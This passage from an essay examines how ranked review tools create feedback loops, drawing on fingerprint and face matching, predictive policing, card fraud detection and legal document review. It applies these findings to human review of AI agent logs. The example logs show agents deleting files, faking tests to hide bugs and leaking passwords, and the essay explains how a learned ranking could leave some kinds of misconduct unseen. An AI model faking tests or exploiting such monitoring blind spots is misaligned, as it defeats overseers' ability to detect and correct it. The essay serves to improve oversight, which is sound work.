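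The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it, either by wrongly ruling it out or by wrongly calling the comparison inconclusive. Position mattered most when examiners spent little time on the comparison. Examiners were also more likely to declare a match with the wrong person's print when that print was near the top of the list, and sometimes did so even when the correct print was further down. The similarity scores displayed with the matching prints had no effect.

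This is strong evidence for the first premise. The participants were professionals, the lists were part of their ordinary work, and the researchers set the position themselves, so differences in print quality don't explain the effect of position. Haste may explain part of the result. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, almost a quarter of examiners missed at least one match in a way consistent with a cursory comparison.

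Giving lower-ranked candidates less time can be sensible, but it weakens the examiner's check on the system's mistakes. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, imagine a system that ranks 95% of its hits first, and warn that examiners may pay less attention to the other candidates or skip them. Suppose an examiner using such a system misses 5% of the matches in first place and 40% of those lower down. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or 6.75%, which obscures the much higher rate for matches the system ranked too low. The low ranking is the system's error, and it also makes the examiner more likely to miss the match.

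More accurate software doesn't necessarily help examiners. According to a research review in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), one study found that newer face-matching systems made the examiner's task harder because the wrong candidates they listed looked more like the person sought. Examiners picked the right face less often when it was on the list and rejected the list less often when it wasn't. Showing people more of the ranking can also introduce errors. Another study tested face examiners working for the Australian government with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, and longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer hits.

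The best-known fingerprint error also shows how several experts can accept the same wrong candidate. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, three FBI examiners attributed a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An examiner hired by Mayfield agreed with them, but the print belonged to another man. AAAS quotes the official inquiry, which concluded that the FBI examiners found up to ten points of unusual similarity and then began to see further features that were not there. AAAS adds that they were improperly influenced by Mayfield's being a Muslim. The ranking was only one possible contributor to the error, but all four experts were judging a candidate whose print closely resembled the one on the bag. As with Dietrich and List's jurors, adding another examiner could not make the shared evidence less misleading.

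### Scores and faces

A more recent experiment, reported in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), appears to contradict the finding that scores have no effect. Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 members of the public online and showed each of them a surveillance image of a robber and three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. The faces appeared in random order with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how closely each face resembled the robber.

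| Displayed score | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Ratings differed clearly with the scores, but whom people identified did not. All three faces belonged to presumably innocent people, so all 110 participants who identified someone were wrong. Neither Dror and Wertheim, who tested examiners' conclusions, nor Stewart and Kukucka found that scores affected the final decision. A rating on a seven-point scale can show a shift in impression too small to change a choice.

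Even the effect on ratings may come from the order of the faces rather than their scores. The first face always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so a participant who tended to rate the first face higher would have produced the same pattern if the page had shown no scores. Dror and Wertheim examined position and scores separately and found that only position mattered. Their result is the better guide to what professionals do, but it doesn't show whether scores influence people without training.

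The participants differed in other ways too. The fingerprint examiners worked through many lists in their own field and may have learned to ignore a number that seldom helped them. The members of the public did one task with scores and one without. Few of them seem to have read closely, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check. But training may not explain much of the difference. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

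The second task suggests that written details may influence people's choices more than numbers do. It paired each face with a randomly assigned biographical detail. Among the 84 people who identified someone, 51.2% chose the man described as having convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% chose the man described as being in prison at the time of the robbery, and 22.6% chose the man described as a military veteran. Participants were mostly White, and this task used Black faces while the other used White ones, so the researchers could not tell whether the effect was larger because of the biographies or because the faces were harder to recognize. If it was the biographies, a written summary such as "this agent has deleted files before" might sway a log reviewer more than a risk score would.

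### If the list learned from the examiner

The lists in the fingerprint and face experiments did not change with the users' decisions, so the experiments show how a ranking affects a choice but not how the choice affects the next ranking. To see what learning could add, suppose that the system trains on the conclusions of the imaginary examiner, who misses 5% of the matches ranked first and 40% of those ranked lower.

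In 10,000 searches with a match on the list, the system puts 9,500 matches first and 500 lower down. The examiner confirms 9,025 of the first group and 300 of the second. Those confirmations make it look as if the system put the match first 96.8% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. The system also gets back 200 of its 500 ranking mistakes labeled "not a match", so two-fifths of the evidence about its own mistakes is wrong. A false identification near the top does further harm, because it rewards the system for ranking the wrong person highly.

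Inverse propensity weighting can't repair these labels if the examiner looked at the print and wrongly ruled it out. The method corrects for an item's chance of being examined, which was 100% in this case, and the error came afterwards. The tool can therefore learn from mistakes about items that an expert examined, as well as from logs that nobody opened, as in the loop described at the start.

The 300 matches that the examiner found lower down would have the opposite effect. Each one indicates that the system ranked a print too low, just as a student's click on the third result did after skipping the second. The system might still improve, but more slowly than with correct labels. The danger is greatest for a kind of print that examiners nearly always miss when it is low on the list. The system would receive mostly false rejections for such prints, rank them even lower, and eventually drop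 them from the part of the list that anyone reads.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing this. AAAS complains that the companies selling fingerprint search systems keep their workings secret, which makes it hard to establish why a search failed. But it also reports that combining the scores of the two best systems in US government tests improved accuracy, which suggests that the systems pick up somewhat different information. By contrast, the text search engines that Harman and Buckley studied tended to miss the same aspect of a question. So whether a second tool provides an independent check has to be measured in each field.

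### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

As a remedy, the Dutch national police are considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates before an examiner sees them. Gibb and Riemen, who describe the plan, say it needs more research. Stewart and Kukucka propose the same for facial recognition, or revealing the scores only after the user has recorded a decision. Dror and Wertheim's evidence suggests that shuffling would matter more than removing the scores.

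A hurried examiner may still favour the first candidate in a shuffled list, but that candidate is there by chance, so the examiner's mistakes no longer mainly affect the matches that the system ranked too low. If two examiners receive different shuffles, their mistakes due to position will also tend to affect different candidates. Their errors are then closer to independent, which makes a second opinion more valuable. Shuffling also lets engineers measure position bias directly by comparing how often people select items in each place when the order is random.

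Hiding the order and scores of fingerprint candidates from examiners withholds useful information. In the FBI's own tests of its matching software, reported in *Next Generation Identification system*, the gap between the first and second candidates' scores was the best sign that the first candidate was the right one. The FBI also found that better matching let its examiners compare fewer candidates per search.

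Shuffling the candidate list makes more work for an examiner who stops on finding a match. Suppose a list of 15 candidates includes one. If the system puts 95% of matches first and scatters the others evenly, the examiner makes roughly 1.4 comparisons on average, compared with 8 on a shuffled list. The extra work may be worthwhile in a murder case but not in a backlog of thefts. When the list contains no match, a careful examiner makes all 15 comparisons either way.

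Shuffling all 10,000 agent logs would lose the benefit of the ranking and leave the reviewer with a random sample. It would be better to let the tool choose the next hundred logs and shuffle only those, provided the reviewer reads the whole batch. This takes the reviewer no extra time, and the log the tool ranked hundredth is as likely as the one it ranked first to be read while the reviewer is fresh and attentive.

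Shuffling cannot help with an item that the tool left out of the batch. When a first search finds nothing, the Dutch police have a second examiner mark the print's features again and run a new search. If that fails too, a third examiner does the same. Each new set of markings can bring up different candidates, so a source that was missing from the first list may appear on a later one.

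## Police patrols and fraud alerts: learning only from what was checked

A fingerprint examiner gives a verdict on every candidate they compare, even if some verdicts are wrong, but most agent logs never get one because nobody opens them. A tool can therefore learn the truth only about items that someone chose to examine, which engineers call the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would return for trial unless the judge releases them. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when only some patients get the definitive test and their doctors' judgement helps decide which.

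Selective labels also make it hard to evaluate the tool. If a reviewer reads only the 1,000 logs that the tool ranked highest, every log known to be serious comes from that 1,000, so the tool seems to have missed nothing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

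### The urn model

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in one area, North, and a black ball for each one in the other, South. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. An area's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of recorded crimes, and each discovery raises that share.

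Suppose the officer finds a crime on 60% of visits to North and 40% of visits to South. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so North should get 60% of them. If the urn starts evenly split, North gets half the patrols and 60% of the new balls. But when its share of the urn reaches 60%, it gets 69% of the new balls (0.36 ÷ 0.52), and when its share reaches 69%, it gets 77%. North's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn never settles at 60%. Ensign and colleagues show that it tends to 100%.

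The model says less about how long this takes. The table shows the average path from ten balls of each colour, ignoring luck.

| Crimes discovered since the start | North's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 60% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 780 | 80% |
| About 8,000 | 90% |
| About 10 million | 99% |

Ensign and colleagues use the example of two areas with crime rates of 11% and 10% to show that even a small difference leads to the same result. By the same arithmetic, though, the area with more crime would reach 60% of patrols after about 1,400 discoveries and 90% only after some 350 billion. Between nearly equal areas, this version of the loop is too slow to matter much. It runs faster if the tool drops old records, because each new discovery then makes up a larger share of its data.

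If both areas have the same crime rate, the tool never learns this, and the final split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to North. The log reviewer's first twelve marks were ten for deletion and two for faked tests. If an urn started with those marks and reviewers found both kinds equally often, deletion would end up with 83% of the attention on average.

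Concentrating patrols can still uncover more crime. With all patrols in North, the officer discovers 0.6 crimes a day, compared with 0.52 if patrols are proportional to crime. An overseer who only wanted to catch as many bad logs as possible might accept this. But with no patrols in South, the records wouldn't show it if crime there doubled.

### Reports from the public

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can call from an area that has no patrol. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and derive a formula for where the split settles. For rates of 60% and 40%, it gives North these shares:

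| Weight on residents' reports | North's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 65% |

A small amount of outside information therefore prevents total concentration, but even a large amount leaves some excess concentration. The formula also assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which this assumption fails. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less crime, regardless of the true crime rate.

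Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding some of the discoveries before the tool learns from them. If 90% of patrols go to North, the tool discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in South. Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime and patrols find 100 crimes, 90 in North and 10 in South. The tool keeps nine from each and correctly treats the areas as equal. Like inverse propensity weighting, the earlier correction for clicks, this method cannot correct the data for an area without patrols. It also wastes data, in this example 82 of the 100 records.

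They tested the model on Oakland, using earlier researchers' estimates of drug use. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the top area and only seven in a randomly chosen one, although estimated drug use in the second area was 64% as high. Dividing patrols between the two in proportion to drug use would have put 61% of police in the top area. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, with the urn gradually losing old balls, the uncorrected model ended up sending all the police there. Adding residents' reports at equal weight brought the share closer to 61%, and the correction brought it to about 61%.

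Ensign and colleagues then simulated a year of patrols using PredPol, a commercial policing program. The patrol shares varied widely from run to run instead of climbing steadily to 100%. With the correction, they varied around the right value. The urn model therefore seems more useful for explaining why such software fails to learn true crime rates than for predicting what it will do in a given year.

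### Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing. They compared PredPol with two simpler maps of where crime had been densest, one based on the past month and the other on at least a year. The simulated police learned of crimes that officers detected. In half of the eight settings, they also learned of 40% of all other crimes through public reports.

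With PredPol, officers became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the longer one, which fits the idea that forgetting speeds up the feedback loop. Yet PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven settings, and its patrols were the most evenly spread in six. A tool can have a stronger feedback loop than the alternatives and still do better for most of a year. By the last day, however, the longer map was the most accurate in six settings.

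The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods didn't grow steadily, and sometimes shrank for a while when new crimes drew patrols elsewhere. Its direction also depended on the data. PredPol mostly shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults only, and towards White ones when it used data on all crimes.

These are still simulations, and Semsar and colleagues did not model deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, discoveries in a heavily patrolled area will fall, which should weaken the loop. They also describe a randomised field trial in which either analysts or an algorithm chose each day's 20 hot spots. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two methods, but it did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time.

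### Fraud alerts and late answers

Card fraud investigators also check only a small share of transactions, but most of the rest are later labelled as fraudulent or genuine. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works at a company that processes card payments. A model scores each transaction for risk, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards, about 100 a day in the experiments. Their findings become labels for training the model. Other cardholders may dispute a charge days or weeks later. If nobody does, the system eventually records the transaction as genuine.

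The investigators' labels are recent, but they are few and cover only transactions the model flagged as suspicious. The later labels are out of date, but they cover nearly all transactions, and the model doesn't affect which ones are labelled. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each set and averaged the two fraud probabilities. They tested this on more than 75 million real transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Their main experiment assumed that the later labels took a week to arrive. The table gives results for 2014–15. The last column is the chance that the model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine transaction.

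| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Quality of the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Later labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, in separate models | 37 | 0.94 |
| All labels at once, with no delay (not possible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |

Keeping the investigators' labels separate from the later ones found 12 more fraudulent cards per 100 checks than pooling them, and 13 more in the 2013 data. Pooling did badly because the later labels vastly outnumber the investigators' labels, which therefore had little influence.

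The model in the first row is the one most similar to an adaptive assistant that learns only from its reviewer. It was second best at choosing which cards to check but worst at ranking transactions overall. It had learned to tell frauds from other suspicious-looking transactions, but had learned less about ordinary ones. A team that tracked only how many of its alerts were correct would have missed the poor overall ranking.

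Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried importance weighting, a relative of the correction for clicks, on the investigators' labels. It lowered the number of fraudulent cards in the model's top 100 from 32 to 26. The method gives the least weight to the riskiest transactions because they are the most likely to be labelled, but they are also the most important for the model to learn from. Ensign and colleagues wanted accurate crime rates in Oakland, while the fraud team wanted as many fraudulent cards as possible in the top 100. A correction can help with the first goal and hurt the second, so the two results are consistent.

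The experiment replayed past transactions and averaged the results over many days, so it didn't test whether the range of fraud the model caught narrowed from week to week. Some of the later labels are also wrong, because a fraud that both the model and the cardholder miss goes into the training data as genuine.

Overseers of AI would need someone outside the review process to report harms, as cardholders report fraud. The owner of a deleted file will probably complain, and a customer may eventually report a bug that a faked test concealed. But if an agent leaks a password and nobody misuses it, there may be no complaint. Outside labels can correct a tool that overlooks some kinds of harm, but only if outsiders notice those harms.

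### When a review behaves like a patrol

A reviewer with a daily quota who reads from the top of the list is limited in much the same way as a police officer, who cannot be in North and South at once. The reviewer could in principle search anywhere, but each deletion log they open takes the place of another. Semsar and colleagues discuss a simulation by Chapman and colleagues that scattered crime at random and sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions. Hot spots appeared within 48 days, but none appeared when the simulation left out the feedback. Semsar and colleagues doubt that the prediction model caused the hot spots, since the limit of ten regions might have been enough to produce them.

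A reviewer's own searches can serve the same purpose as residents' reports, because they bring in logs that the ranking missed. By the urn formula, giving these searches even a tenth of the weight would make a large difference, but only if they turn up each kind of misconduct in its true proportion. A reviewer who expects deletion will mostly search for it. Team habits can also skew what the tool learns. If every reviewer skips long logs, the tool can only extrapolate to them from short ones, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation may be wrong.

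Runaway concentration is also more likely when a team monitors a continuous stream of logs than when it reviews a closed archive. New cases can keep arriving in the stream, just as a neighbourhood produces new crimes every day. An archive with 300 deletion cases eventually runs out of them, and an accurate ranking must then move on to something else.

It also matters whether the tool counts total discoveries or discoveries per log opened. The urn model counts only visits that find a crime. If patrols visit North 900 times and South 100 times, and half the visits to each area find a crime, the urn model records 450 discoveries in North and 50 in South. Dividing by the number of visits would show that the two areas have the same rate. Rocchio's rule is closer to the urn model because it gives rejected items little weight. A classifier that learns equally from serious and harmless logs is closer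 to dividing by visits.

Dividing doesn't protect against early bad luck. Suppose 10% of leakage logs are serious and the reviewer opens five. There is a 59% chance that all five are harmless. If they are, a tool that always shows the kind of log with the best record would rank leakage logs below a kind that is serious 5% of the time, and might never show leakage logs again.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far from the best one as its settings allow. We can picture their example as a lender whose applicants would all repay. The model starts with a slight preference for a group that makes up 10% of applicants. The lender accepts only that group, sees every loan repaid, and retrains the model, which then prefers the group as strongly as it can. If the model had been trained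 on outcomes for all applicants, it would have had no preference. The model has only one adjustable number, so the example shows what can happen rather than what usually does. They propose giving each case with an unknown outcome a range of possible risks and training the model against the worst case in that range. In lending simulations, this performed nearly as well as training with every outcome known.

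Tools that never explore can still succeed. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found the exact condition under which learners that always take the option that currently looks best succeed in the long run. It depends on how much the results of some options reveal about the others. If logs of leakage and tampering share telltale features, the tool can learn about one from labels on the other. Such labels help less with a wholly new kind of misconduct.

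Another option is to add some randomness to the ranking. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that investigates 1,000 claims, one after another. Each claim had two features that raised the risk of fraud. When the insurer always investigated the claim it rated most likely to be fraudulent, it kept choosing claims with both features at their maximum. It learned the features' combined effect but misestimated their separate effects. When it instead chose claims at random, with a higher chance of selecting those more likely to be fraudulent, it learned both effects correctly.

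Random checks find less fraud. In that simulation, a claim with both features at their maximum was fraudulent 88% of the time, compared with 73% for one in the middle of the range, where the random draws tended to fall. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check a transaction that is informative but probably genuine, because each such check takes time from checking a riskier one.

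## Legal document review: whether a learned ranking misses whole categories

A lawyer's archive holds a fixed number of documents, whereas police patrols can keep finding crime in the same area. In a lawsuit, each side can request documents from the other, such as everything about how an insurer set its reserves. The other side must then search its own files, often hundreds of thousands of emails, and hand over whatever fits. Searchers are bad at judging when they have found enough. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average had found 20%.

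In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and a program called a classifier learns from these labels to sort or rank the rest. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) compare the most consistent assisted reviews in a 2009 evaluation with manual review. On average, the assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents (their recall) and the manual reviews found 59%, but this difference could be due to chance. Of the documents selected in the assisted reviews, 85% were relevant, compared with 32% in the manual reviews, and people had to read only 2% of the collection in the assisted reviews.

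### Continuous active learning, step by step

Cormack and Grossman developed the version of technology-assisted review that is closest to an adaptive assistant, continuous active learning. It is a form of relevance feedback, with a classifier in place of Rocchio's formula. Their 2015 version works as follows:

1. The reviewer finds one relevant document with an ordinary search, or the tool starts from a written description of what is wanted.
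2. The tool draws 100 random documents from the collection and provisionally labels them "not relevant".
3. It trains a classifier on these and on everything labelled so far, then discards the 100 provisional labels.
4. It shows the reviewer the highest-scoring unread documents, beginning with a batch of one.
5. The reviewer labels the batch, and the labels join the training set.
6. The tool makes the next batch a tenth larger, rounded up, and returns to step 2 with a new random draw.

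The first batches are tiny, so the tool has trained ten times by the time the reviewer has read 55 documents, and 31 times by about 1,000.

The random documents give the classifier something to contrast with its single relevant example. If 1% of the collection is relevant, one of the 100 provisional labels will be wrong on average, but the tool discards these labels after one round. Treating the random documents as irrelevant could still make it harder to find misconduct that looks like normal work. A log with a faked test resembles thousands of logs of real tests, and nearly every draw will include some of those, labeled as irrelevant.

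The reviewer has few other ways to steer this tool. Cormack and Grossman wanted it that way, partly because a lawyer for one side may have little incentive to search well for the other.

Simple active learning instead shows the reviewer the documents the classifier is least sure about, and simple passive learning trains the classifier on a random or hand-picked set. In both, the trained classifier then sorts the rest of the collection. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols*, Cormack and Grossman compared these two methods with continuous active learning on eight review tasks, using a simulated reviewer. Continuous active learning found the largest number of relevant documents for a given amount of reading.

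### The missed cluster

A tool trained on what the reviewer has already found may return more of the same and miss a whole category. The best evidence for this objection comes from *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007), which reports that after 100 rounds of active learning on a collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in clusters that the classifier had missed entirely. For stories about war, a classifier trained on every available label had a recall of 77%, compared with 54% for one trained by 200 rounds of active learning.

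One attempted fix made the tool choose from documents containing at least one of ten words typical of the documents already labelled. Recall for the war stories rose to about 69%. The average gain over 43 categories was much smaller, about 5% of the previous recall, and the rarest categories didn't benefit.

However, their tool used simple active learning, which picks the documents whose relevance is least certain, and the researchers measured how well the resulting classifier sorted documents that nobody had read. Continuous active learning picks the documents most likely to be relevant and counts a document as found only once the reviewer has seen it. Its classifier can be wrong about a cluster of documents at round 100 and still reach it at round 200, if the reviewer is still reading.

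### Recall by category

Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested the objection directly. They simulated reviews of a broad topic that contained several narrower categories, either file types or sub-topics, and measured recall for each category and for the whole topic. By the time the tool had found nearly all the relevant documents, it had also found nearly all of those in each category.

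High overall recall guarantees high recall only for large categories. If overall recall is 95% and a category contains half the relevant documents, its recall must be at least 90%. A category with a tenth of them could have recall as low as 50%, and one with a twentieth could be missed entirely. So the test is informative mainly about small categories.

A later evaluation gave the same result with other systems. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a competition for methods that aim to get as close to 100% recall as is practical. Assessors sorted the relevant documents into subfolders by subject. According to Grossman and Cormack, the systems with high recall overall also had high recall in each subfolder. They add that an independent study, published on the blog of the e-discovery company Catalyst, reached the same conclusion.

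Much of this evidence comes from the people who invented and advocate the method, and the rest comes from a company in the same business. Still, the agreement across file types, sub-topics and subfolders makes it unlikely that a learned ranking necessarily leaves out categories.

### Running out of the easy cases

Grossman and Cormack suggest that the tool may find some categories of documents sooner than others, but that once documents in one category become scarce, it moves on to the next until it has found every category.

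For example, suppose an archive of 10,000 agent logs contains 300 deletion cases and 40 faked tests, and the reviewer finds all 300 deletion cases within the first 400 logs. With no deletion cases left, the tool offers logs that resemble them, such as routine clean-ups. The reviewer marks these as harmless, so the classifier gives delete commands less weight. Other features of the deletion cases, such as signs that the agent ignored an instruction, now matter more and may bring up a faked test. Once the reviewer marks it as serious, the tool learns the vocabulary of faked tests and can find the others.

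The ranking is weakest at finding the first faked test. If nothing about the deletion cases hints at it, the reviewer can find it only by chance. With 40 faked tests scattered at random among the 9,600 remaining logs, the first will turn up after about 230 logs on average. With only five, it will take about 1,600. It will take longer if faked tests look like logs the reviewer has already rejected.

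The reviewer also needs enough time to get through the first category. If the archive contained 1,500 deletion cases, a reviewer who could read only 1,000 logs might see almost nothing else. Coverage would be very poor even though the ranking was accurate and the reviewer made no mistakes.

### Where the search starts

Cormack and Grossman found that the choice of starting document made little difference in the end, although the first relevant document might be expected to decide which category the tool finds. They tried three kinds of starting document on four legal topics: the top result of a keyword search, a random relevant document, and a text made from the opposing side's request. All three generally reached moderate recall with less reading than the older version of their method, and at very high recall there was no clear difference between the versions. The starting document also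 made little difference in the end in their tests on many other topics.

*Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies* (Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used four real legal matters with roughly 280,000 to 410,000 documents each. It combined five ways of choosing 500 starting documents with six ways of choosing the next 250 in each round, and measured how much reading it took to find 75% of the relevant documents. The choice of starting documents usually mattered little, except when relevant documents were rare or the tool always chose the top-ranked documents next.

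An overseer is likely to be in both situations, because serious misconduct is presumably rare and the tool puts the most suspicious logs first. The two studies are largely compatible, since a poor start can delay a category without preventing the tool from reaching it. But if the reviewer stops at 75% recall, a delayed category may be in the quarter of relevant documents that haven't been found.

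### When to stop

The result on categories therefore depends on the stopping rule. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes many such rules. A common one is to stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row, but earlier studies found that this often gives low recall or saves little work.

The "knee method" looks for the bend in the curve of relevant documents found and compares the rate of discovery before and after it. Once the reviewer has read at least 1,000 documents and found at least 150 relevant ones, the review stops if the earlier rate was at least six times the later one. Grossman and Cormack found that a simpler rule, stopping when the irrelevant documents outnumber the relevant ones by more than 1,000, worked equally well.

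Both rules can end the review before the reviewer sees any example of a small category. Suppose the archive with 300 deletion cases also contains only five faked tests, again scattered at random among the remaining logs. If no faked test turns up, the knee method stops at 1,000 logs and the simpler rule at about 1,600. The chance of seeing none of the five is 72% under the knee method and 51% under the simpler rule. When that happens, recall is still 98%, because the reviewer has found 300 of the 305 serious logs. With 40 faked tests, the chance of seeing none falls to about 8% under the knee method and 0.5% under the simpler rule.

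Under another rule, the "target method", reviewers first search at random until they find ten relevant documents. The tool then starts without any information about those ten, and the review stops when it has found them all. Cormack and Grossman proved that this gives at least 70% recall 95% of the time. The ten documents are a more independent check than the shape of the curve because the tool had no part in choosing them, but they are too few to reliably include one from a small category. If five of 305 serious logs show faked tests, there is only about a 15% chance that the ten include one of those five.

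Random samples can also mislead if reviewers consult them repeatedly. In a common procedure, the team labels a random sample in advance and stops the review the first time the tool has found a target share, such as half, of the relevant documents in the sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove that true recall tends to fall short of the target because the team stops as soon as the estimate reaches it, even if by chance. With ten relevant documents in the sample and a target of 50%, average recall in their simplest example is about 45%. They derive stopping rules that correct for this, and in some cases the reviewer only has to find one more relevant document from the sample before stopping.

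Bron and colleagues instead run an ensemble of classifiers and estimate how many relevant documents remain using Chao's estimator, a relative of the wildlife-counting formula for two reviewers. A large number of documents found by only one classifier suggests that there are more to discover. In its basic form, the estimator squares the number of documents found by exactly one classifier and divides by double the number found by exactly two. If 60 relevant documents were each found by one classifier only and 90 by exactly two, the estimate is 60² ÷ 180, or 20 documents still unseen.

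In simulations, the rule performed well on several datasets. But it has the same weakness as the two-reviewer estimate that missed the 15 hidden logs. The classifiers all learn from one reviewer's labels, and if none of them can detect a faked test, faked tests add nothing to either count.

### Two tools in an Irish lawsuit

Most of these studies replay labels that people had already assigned. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, reports a test of two tools during a real case over a failed insurance company, with claims of about $1 billion. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents. The opposing side had made 55 requests, which the researchers merged into ten. The barristers reviewed each merged request once with Cormack and Grossman's tool and once with a leading commercial tool, and were to stop when fewer than 5% of documents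 were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

The case settled before the work was finished, so recall was estimated for only six requests. An independent reviewer, who did not know how the barristers had labelled the documents, judged the samples used for these estimates.

| Subject of the request | Recall, Cormack and Grossman's tool | Recall, commercial tool | Documents read, Cormack and Grossman's tool | Documents read, commercial tool |
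|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 81% | 65% | 33,200 | 34,700 |
| Claims handling | 87% | 69% | 43,200 | 47,600 |
| Underwriting and pricing | 56% | 54% | 4,900 | 8,890 |
| Audit work | 78% | 24% | 4,000 | 2,920 |
| Dealings with a related business | 59% | 42% | 4,700 | 9,030 |
| Financing and guarantees | 93% | 55% | 4,400 | 4,700 |

Cormack and Grossman's tool had higher recall on all six requests and needed less reading on five, though the barristers ended the commercial tool's review of claims handling slightly early. On audit work, under the same stopping rule, Cormack and Grossman's tool found 78% of the relevant documents and the commercial tool found 24%. The commercial tool's own test, which samples the unread documents, estimated its recall on financing at 91%, when it was actually 55%.

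The commercial tool filled 70% of each batch with top-ranked documents, 20% with documents that had middling scores, and 10% with random ones. This mixture was meant to expose the classifier to every kind of relevant document, but O'Halloran and colleagues think it may have contributed to the tool's low recall. It could also have triggered the stopping rule too soon. If 7% of the top-ranked documents are relevant and none of the others are, a batch of 200 top-ranked documents contains 14 relevant ones and the review continues. A mixed batch of the same size contains about ten, which is right at the 5% threshold.

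The comparison can't show that random documents are harmful, because the tools also used different learning algorithms and the commercial one had undisclosed settings. Cormack and Grossman were also among the researchers. The recall figures are for merged requests, so they don't show whether recall was low for any of the original 55.

### Reviewers who change their minds

Real reviewers are less consistent than simulated ones, which give a document the same label no matter when it appears. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if two competent reviewers each pick 100 relevant documents from a collection, they will typically have about 67 in common. When Virginia's senior state records archivist relabelled emails without seeing his first labels, the overlap between his two sets ranged from 60% to 81% across three topics.

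This helps to explain why recall in the Irish case was lower than the simulations suggest, since the independent reviewer would have disagreed with some of the barristers' labels even if the tools had found everything. Reviewers also miss some of the relevant documents that the tool does find. In one American case, a party reported 81% recall for its software, but Grossman and Cormack estimate that reviewers recognised only about 70% of the relevant documents it selected, which reduces recall for the whole review to about 57%.

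Random inconsistency in reviewers' judgements would slow the tool down, but a shift in judgement caused by the ranking could lead it to favour the wrong documents. In a user study reported in Roegiest's *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery* (2017), people were significantly less likely to mark a document as relevant when the system chose the documents most likely to be relevant than when it chose documents at random or ones it was uncertain about. The Cornell students' clicks also depended on the quality of the surrounding results.

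This could mislead the log reviewer just when the ranking should move on to a new category. After 300 blatant deletions, the first faked test may look like a minor lapse. If the reviewer marks it as harmless, the classifier learns to rank other faked tests lower. A simulation with fixed labels can't produce this error, because the first example of a new category is always labelled correctly.

### When there is no request to answer

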